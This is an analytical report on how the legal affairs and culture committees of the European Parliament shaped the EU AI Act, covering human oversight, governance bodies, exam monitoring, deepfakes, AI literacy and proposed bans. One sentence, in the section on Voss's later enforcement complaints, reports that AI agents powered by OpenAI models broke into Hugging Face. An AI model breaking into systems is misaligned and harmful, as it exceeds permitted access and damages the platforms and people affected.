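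In Article 14, JURI made human oversight proportionate to a system's risks and required the people in charge to have enough training, support and authority. It also qualified the Commission's proposed "stop" button. The button should halt the system in a safe state, but was not needed if human intervention would increase the risks or impair the system's performance. These changes went into the mandate. The final Act keeps proportionality and the safe halt but drops the exception for performance. JURI's list of topics for voluntary codes of conduct in Article 69, another article under its exclusive competence, also went into the mandate. The committee's texts on AI literacy and deepfakes overlap with the culture committee's work.

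### The Board, the AI Office and advisory bodies

The Commission's proposal made the European Artificial Intelligence Board a purely advisory body chaired by the Commission. JURI wanted an independent body with its own legal personality, staff and budget, chaired jointly by the Commission and a representative of the member states. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a full member under the Commission's proposal, would become a non-voting observer.

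The Board's most important new power was to settle disputes between countries. If a case involved several member states, the authority in the country where the provider or user had its central administration would take the lead. The authorities would try to agree, and if they seriously disagreed, the Board would issue a binding decision within three months. The GDPR has a similar system.

Agence Europe called the Board a cause "dear to the rapporteur". But Voss told Mangin that he would not be "a fan" of creating a full EU agency in the AI Act, though it might be worth considering if it also covered the EU's laws on digital markets and services. The committee postponed the question by asking the Commission to consider an agency within three years of the Act's application.

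Parliament's mandate replaced the Board with an AI Office. According to the European Parliament, the Office would be an independent EU body in Brussels, accountable to Parliament and the Council. It would coordinate joint investigations and mediate in serious disagreements between authorities. The mandate kept the independence JURI wanted, but mediation is much weaker than a binding decision.

JURI and ITRE both wanted outside experts to have a regular role. ITRE proposed an advisory council. JURI wanted to revive the High-Level Expert Group, with equal numbers of experts from small firms, large companies, research, trade unions and employers, and civil society. The group would meet the Board every quarter. The mandate created an advisory forum with a similar mix of members. Because both committees had asked for such a body, the forum cannot be credited to either without a closer match in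 wording.

The final Act restores the Board as an advisory body of member states' representatives, not the independent body JURI proposed. Its AI Office is part of the Commission, although Parliament had proposed an independent one. The Act also keeps an advisory forum and adds a scientific panel.

### Voss on the finished Act

After Parliament's vote, Voss told the Greek newspaper To Vima that the final Act was an important step and more flexible than many earlier digital laws. But he found the text vague, which he blamed on the rush before the 2024 European elections, and called the governance system "over-complicated". He also thought the EU had done too little to promote the opportunities of AI.

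Since then, his main complaint has been poor enforcement. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) called the AI Office "massively understaffed". It had around 85 employees, but only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the Act, and he wanted more than 200.

In September 2026 Voss said that the Commission was responding too slowly to rapid advances in AI and their security risks, according to Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an interview with Voss after AI agents powered by OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field.

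More staff would not solve every problem that the break-in exposed. Uuk also cites a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act applied to the case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. JURI had asked for such an exemption.

Voss also said that the EU had neglected liability for harm caused by AI. He was Parliament's rapporteur for a directive on the subject, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a plenary debate in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. On this issue, Voss is closer to the Socialists and Greens than to Kokalari.

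## Marcel Kolaja and the culture committee: education, media, AI literacy and proposed bans

Marcel Kolaja of the Czech Pirate Party sat in the European Parliament with the Greens/EFA group until July 2024. The culture and education committee (CULT) made him its rapporteur on 13 July 2021, six months before Maydell and Voss got their roles. He was a substitute in CULT but a full member of the internal market committee, one of the two lead committees, so he could also table amendments and vote there.

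While still working on his draft, Kolaja argued in *The AI Act from the CULT perspective* that the EU should ban practices that endanger fundamental rights, without exceptions. He feared that governments would use security as an excuse for mass surveillance, citing Hungary, whose government he accused of persecuting journalists in the name of national security. He wrote that the proposed bans did not apply to public authorities safeguarding public security. This was an overstatement, because the Commission's ban on social scoring specifically targeted public authorities, and only the ban on live biometric identification by police had security exceptions.

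Kolaja also wanted independent bodies to check high-risk systems, because the proposal let many providers assess their own systems. He wanted authorities and civil society to be able to audit a system's code and data at any time, which he thought open-source software would make possible. CULT adopted neither demand, only a general principle that AI should be auditable.

He presented the draft on 15 March 2022, and the committee planned to vote in mid-May, according to the European Parliament. It voted a month later than planned. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) contains 71 amendments and lists 15 organisations and experts who gave Kolaja input. They include the digital rights groups Access Now and EDRi, the technology company Huawei, and Scio, a Czech company that runs school tests.

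### Exam monitoring and the choice of study

The Commission's Annex III listed two educational uses as high-risk: deciding who gets into a school or course, and assessing students. The culture committee added systems that detect prohibited behaviour during tests and systems that determine what a student should study.

Many schools and universities began using exam-monitoring software, known as e-proctoring, during the pandemic, when students took exams at home. The software typically watches a student through a webcam and flags possible cheating. In a press release by the European Pirate Party (2022), Kolaja said that passing or failing an exam makes a huge difference to a person, so schools could not leave exam monitoring to technology without proper rules. He worried that a system trained mostly on lighter skin might wrongly report that a darker-skinned student was holding a dark object,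 and that the student could then become a suspect. He also worried that systems that recommend courses might suggest computing only to boys.

High-risk status addresses these worries fairly directly, because providers must check their data for bias and design the system so people can oversee it. In a recital, the committee gave the further reason that monitoring students' behaviour and emotions interferes with their privacy.

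The same recital exempts plagiarism checks without giving a reason. Unlike exam monitoring, a plagiarism checker examines a finished paper and does not watch the student. But a student falsely accused of plagiarism can also lose a degree, so Kolaja's argument about exams applies here too. The exemption probably came from Peter Pollák, a Slovak member of the centre-right EPP. Parltrack's *42 Amendments of Peter POLLÁK related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes one from 1 April 2022 that would have exempted AI used "to check fraud at test or exam, such as plagiarism". Read literally, this would also have exempted exam monitoring, which the same amendment classed as high-risk. The committee avoided the contradiction by limiting the exemption to checks of assessments such as exam papers.

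The mandate lists exam monitoring in nearly the same words as CULT and under the same letters, (bb). CULT's influence is even clearer in the preamble. The committee wrote that AI in education was "crucial" to help "modernise entire education systems", to raise quality "both offline and online" and to reach a broader audience. The mandate repeats this sentence but replaces "crucial" with "important". The mandate leaves out the plagiarism exemption.

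CULT's entry on the choice of study changed more. The mandate covers systems that assess the appropriate level of education for a person and materially influence the level that person can reach. Kolaja had described a system that steers girls away from computing. Such a system affects which field they study, but not necessarily the level they reach, so the mandate's entry might not cover it.

The committee also amended Article 6, the only article on which it shared in the decision, according to Taylor Wessing's overview. It added a reason for classing Annex III systems as high-risk, which was the harm they could do to people and their rights, the environment or the democratic order, but every system on the list would still have been high-risk. Despite CULT's share in the decision, the mandate included the condition of a significant risk of harm, which would have let a provider argue that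 its exam software did not qualify as high-risk.

The final Act keeps exam monitoring and the entry on levels of education, and covers institutions "at all levels". A committee of the Finnish parliament, the Eduskunta, complained that an error in the official translation left the education sector less fully covered than intended, and asked for a quick correction. Under the Digital Omnibus, the duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

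### News and recommendations

In the introduction to the opinion, Kolaja proposes classifying two more uses of AI as high-risk: creating or disseminating machine-generated news articles for news outlets, and recommending or ranking audiovisual content. Neither is among the committee's amendments to Annex III, so the introduction apparently still describes his draft, much as Maydell's introduction does on benchmarking.

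In its Article 52(3a), the committee settled for requiring providers and users of systems that "recommend, disseminate and order" news or cultural content to tell people the main parameters behind content moderation and personalised suggestions. A video service, for instance, might have had to explain that it ranks films by what a viewer has watched before, but it would not have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The information also had to include "a disclaimer", but the committee did not specify its contents.

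A press text republished by IEU Monitoring (2022) described the new transparency duties as covering AI that generates news, but Article 52(3a) covers only recommending, disseminating and ordering. A machine-written article would have needed a label only if it fell under the committee's separate rule on deepfakes.

The mandate does not include Article 52(3a). Article 52 was in the legal affairs committee's exclusive competence, so CULT's amendment had no special protection there. On recommendations, though, the mandate went further than CULT and partly in the direction of Kolaja's original plan. It listed the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but only where they recommend content that users have posted, so it would not have covered a film streaming service or a newspaper's website. The idea it shares with Kolaja's plan is too general, and the scope too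 different, to credit this entry to him.

The final Act dropped the entry. Under the Act, however, anyone who publishes AI-generated news or other text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

### Deepfakes

The Commission proposed that users of AI systems should disclose when realistic images, audio or video were artificial. CULT and the legal affairs committee (JURI) both extended this to text, but they disagreed about which fakes needed a label and how to treat art.

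CULT kept the Commission's broad scope, which included fake objects, places and events. The disclosure had to be clear, timely, visible and "repetitive". Works that were evidently artistic, creative or fictional needed no label. Pollák had proposed the word "repetitive" and an exemption for such works in April, so this part of the opinion may be more his work than Kolaja's. The committee also removed the exception for police and prosecutors.

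JURI's rule covered only content that showed people, without their consent, saying or doing things they never said or did. The label had to name whoever made the content, if possible. Creative works still needed a disclosure that they contained such material, but it could not "hamper the display of the work".

If a film-maker used AI to show a dead politician saying invented words, the film would need no label under CULT's rule, while under JURI's a note in the opening titles might be enough. A fake photograph of a burning building with no people in it would need a label under CULT's rule but not under JURI's.

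The mandate reproduces JURI's rule almost word for word, including the lighter duty for creative works, as one would expect in an article under JURI's exclusive competence. Like JURI's rule, it omits fakes that do not depict people. The final Act closes this gap by again covering persons, objects, places, entities and events, but keeps a light disclosure duty for creative works. It follows JURI's approach rather than CULT's on art, though its scope is closer to CULT's text, which had kept the Commission's wording on that point.

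### AI literacy

CULT's Article 4b would have required the EU and its member states to promote AI literacy through education and training. Providers and users would have had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate enough for the systems they worked with. The training would have had to cover how AI works, its benefits and risks, and the likelihood and severity of any harm.

The duty applied to every AI system, whatever its risk. A shop with a simple chatbot would have had to teach its staff how the software can go wrong, just as a school with exam-monitoring software would. CULT repeated the duty in the articles on transparency, human oversight, users and codes of conduct, and added it to the provider's risk management.

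JURI adopted an Article 4b three months later, and most of its text is identical. The differences show which version the lead committees used:

| | CULT, June 2022 | JURI, September 2022 | Mandate, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose needs count | "groups of operators concerned" | "different needs of groups of providers, users and affected persons" | as JURI, with "deployers" for "users" |
| When literacy is sufficient | when it helps operators to "fully comply with and benefit from trustworthy AI" | when it helps providers and users to "ensure compliance and enforcement" | as JURI, with "deployers" for "users" |

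The mandate therefore took its text from JURI's version. But JURI voted after CULT, so JURI probably revised CULT's article, unless both committees worked from a common draft. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist on the legal affairs committee, voted for the CULT opinion as a substitute, so he could have taken the text from one committee to the other.

The lead committees shortened the article slightly, dropping the details about the severity and probability of harm. They also left out some of CULT's repetitions. eucrim's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* reports that the mandate separately required the people supervising high-risk systems to be competent, properly qualified and trained.

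Article 4 of the final Act keeps the duty on companies and other organisations. Since 2 February 2025, they have had to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. Most of the wording on staff is the same as in the two committee opinions. The article drops the duty on the EU and its member states to promote literacy, along with the phrase about "democratic control".

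In its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to shift responsibility for AI literacy from companies to the member states and itself. The culture committee (CULT) opposed this. Its opinion of 6 March 2026, drafted by the French Socialist Emma Rafowicz, deleted the recital explaining the change, according to the European Parliament. The Omnibus is now in force, so companies' current duties are set out in the amended Act rather than the 2024 wording.

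### The bans that CULT left out

In the introduction to the opinion, Kolaja also called for extending the ban on social scoring to private companies, because scoring could lead to discrimination and exclusion whoever did it. He wanted to ban remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in publicly accessible places, because he saw it as a danger to freedom of assembly and to the work of journalists and activists. He referred to Parliament's October 2021 resolution on AI in criminal law, for which he had drafted the internal market committee's opinion, according to Parltrack's *2 Opinions of Marcel KOLAJA*.

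The committee nevertheless proposed no amendments to Article 5, which contains the bans. The European Pirate Party explained that most of the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiated for the other political groups, considered the article outside the scope of the opinion and left it to the lead committees.

The limits of CULT's remit probably don't fully explain why its opinion left out police use of facial recognition, since CULT amended Articles 13, 14 and 52, which were in JURI's exclusive competence. The issue was among the most disputed in the Act, and leaving it out made it easier for every group to support the opinion.

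One amendment would still have affected a ban indirectly. The Commission had defined a publicly accessible space as a physical place. CULT deleted the word "physical" and explained in a recital that the term should include virtual places. The ban on live biometric identification by police applied in publicly accessible spaces, so under CULT's definition it could have extended to the internet. The mandate kept the restriction to physical places.

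Kolaja had also tried to add bans through individual amendments. Parltrack's *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 13 amendments without naming the committees. The amendments are numbered in the order of the bill, and comparing their numbers with those of Pollák's dated amendments shows that five of Kolaja's belong to CULT and eight to the lead committees.

In CULT, he proposed to ban emotion recognition except for health and research. He argued that the technology is based on the assumption of a universal link between facial expressions and emotions and does not account for cultural differences. He also wanted to ban exam monitoring of minors, because pupils cannot realistically refuse when their school requires it. After the vote, he welcomed high-risk status for exam monitoring, although this was less than the ban he had sought for minors.

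Kolaja's eight amendments in the lead committees all concern recitals, mostly on biometric identification. They would have ruled out its use on recorded as well as live footage. He called its use on recorded footage a "surveillance time machine" because the police could trace a person's movements and contacts far into the past.

| | What Kolaja wanted | Mandate, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
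| Social scoring by private bodies | ban | ban | ban |
| Live biometric identification in public places | ban | ban | ban for police, with exceptions |
| Biometric identification on recorded footage | ban | ban, except for police investigating serious crimes with a court's approval | high-risk |
| Emotion recognition | ban, except for health and research | ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
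| Exam monitoring of minors | ban | high-risk | high-risk |

The mandate came close to Kolaja's position, but many others shared that position. In their joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for bans on social scoring, emotion recognition and biometric identification in public places. Pollák, from a different political group, proposed on 13 June 2022 to delete every exception to the ban on live identification by police. A deletion is also hard to trace to its source, because it leaves no wording to compare.

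The ban on emotion recognition did not come from the April 2022 draft by Benifei and Tudorache. Access Now's *EU Parliament’s Draft Of AI Act* welcomed the draft's ban on using AI to predict whether individuals will commit crimes, but criticised the draft for not banning emotion recognition. That ban must have been added later, through members' amendments or negotiations between the groups. Kolaja's list contains no such amendment in the lead committees, so other members probably brought the ban to those committees.

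His wording is easier to recognise in the mandate's recital 18, on live biometric identification. Kolaja had written that the technology could give those who deploy it in public spaces "a position of uncontrollable power". The mandate repeats this, along with his addition that the rights at stake are "at the core to the Rule of Law", including the grammatical error. Neither phrase is in the Commission's proposal or the CULT opinion. Other members may have signed or tabled the same amendment, but the text reached the mandate through the lead committees, where Kolaja also sat.
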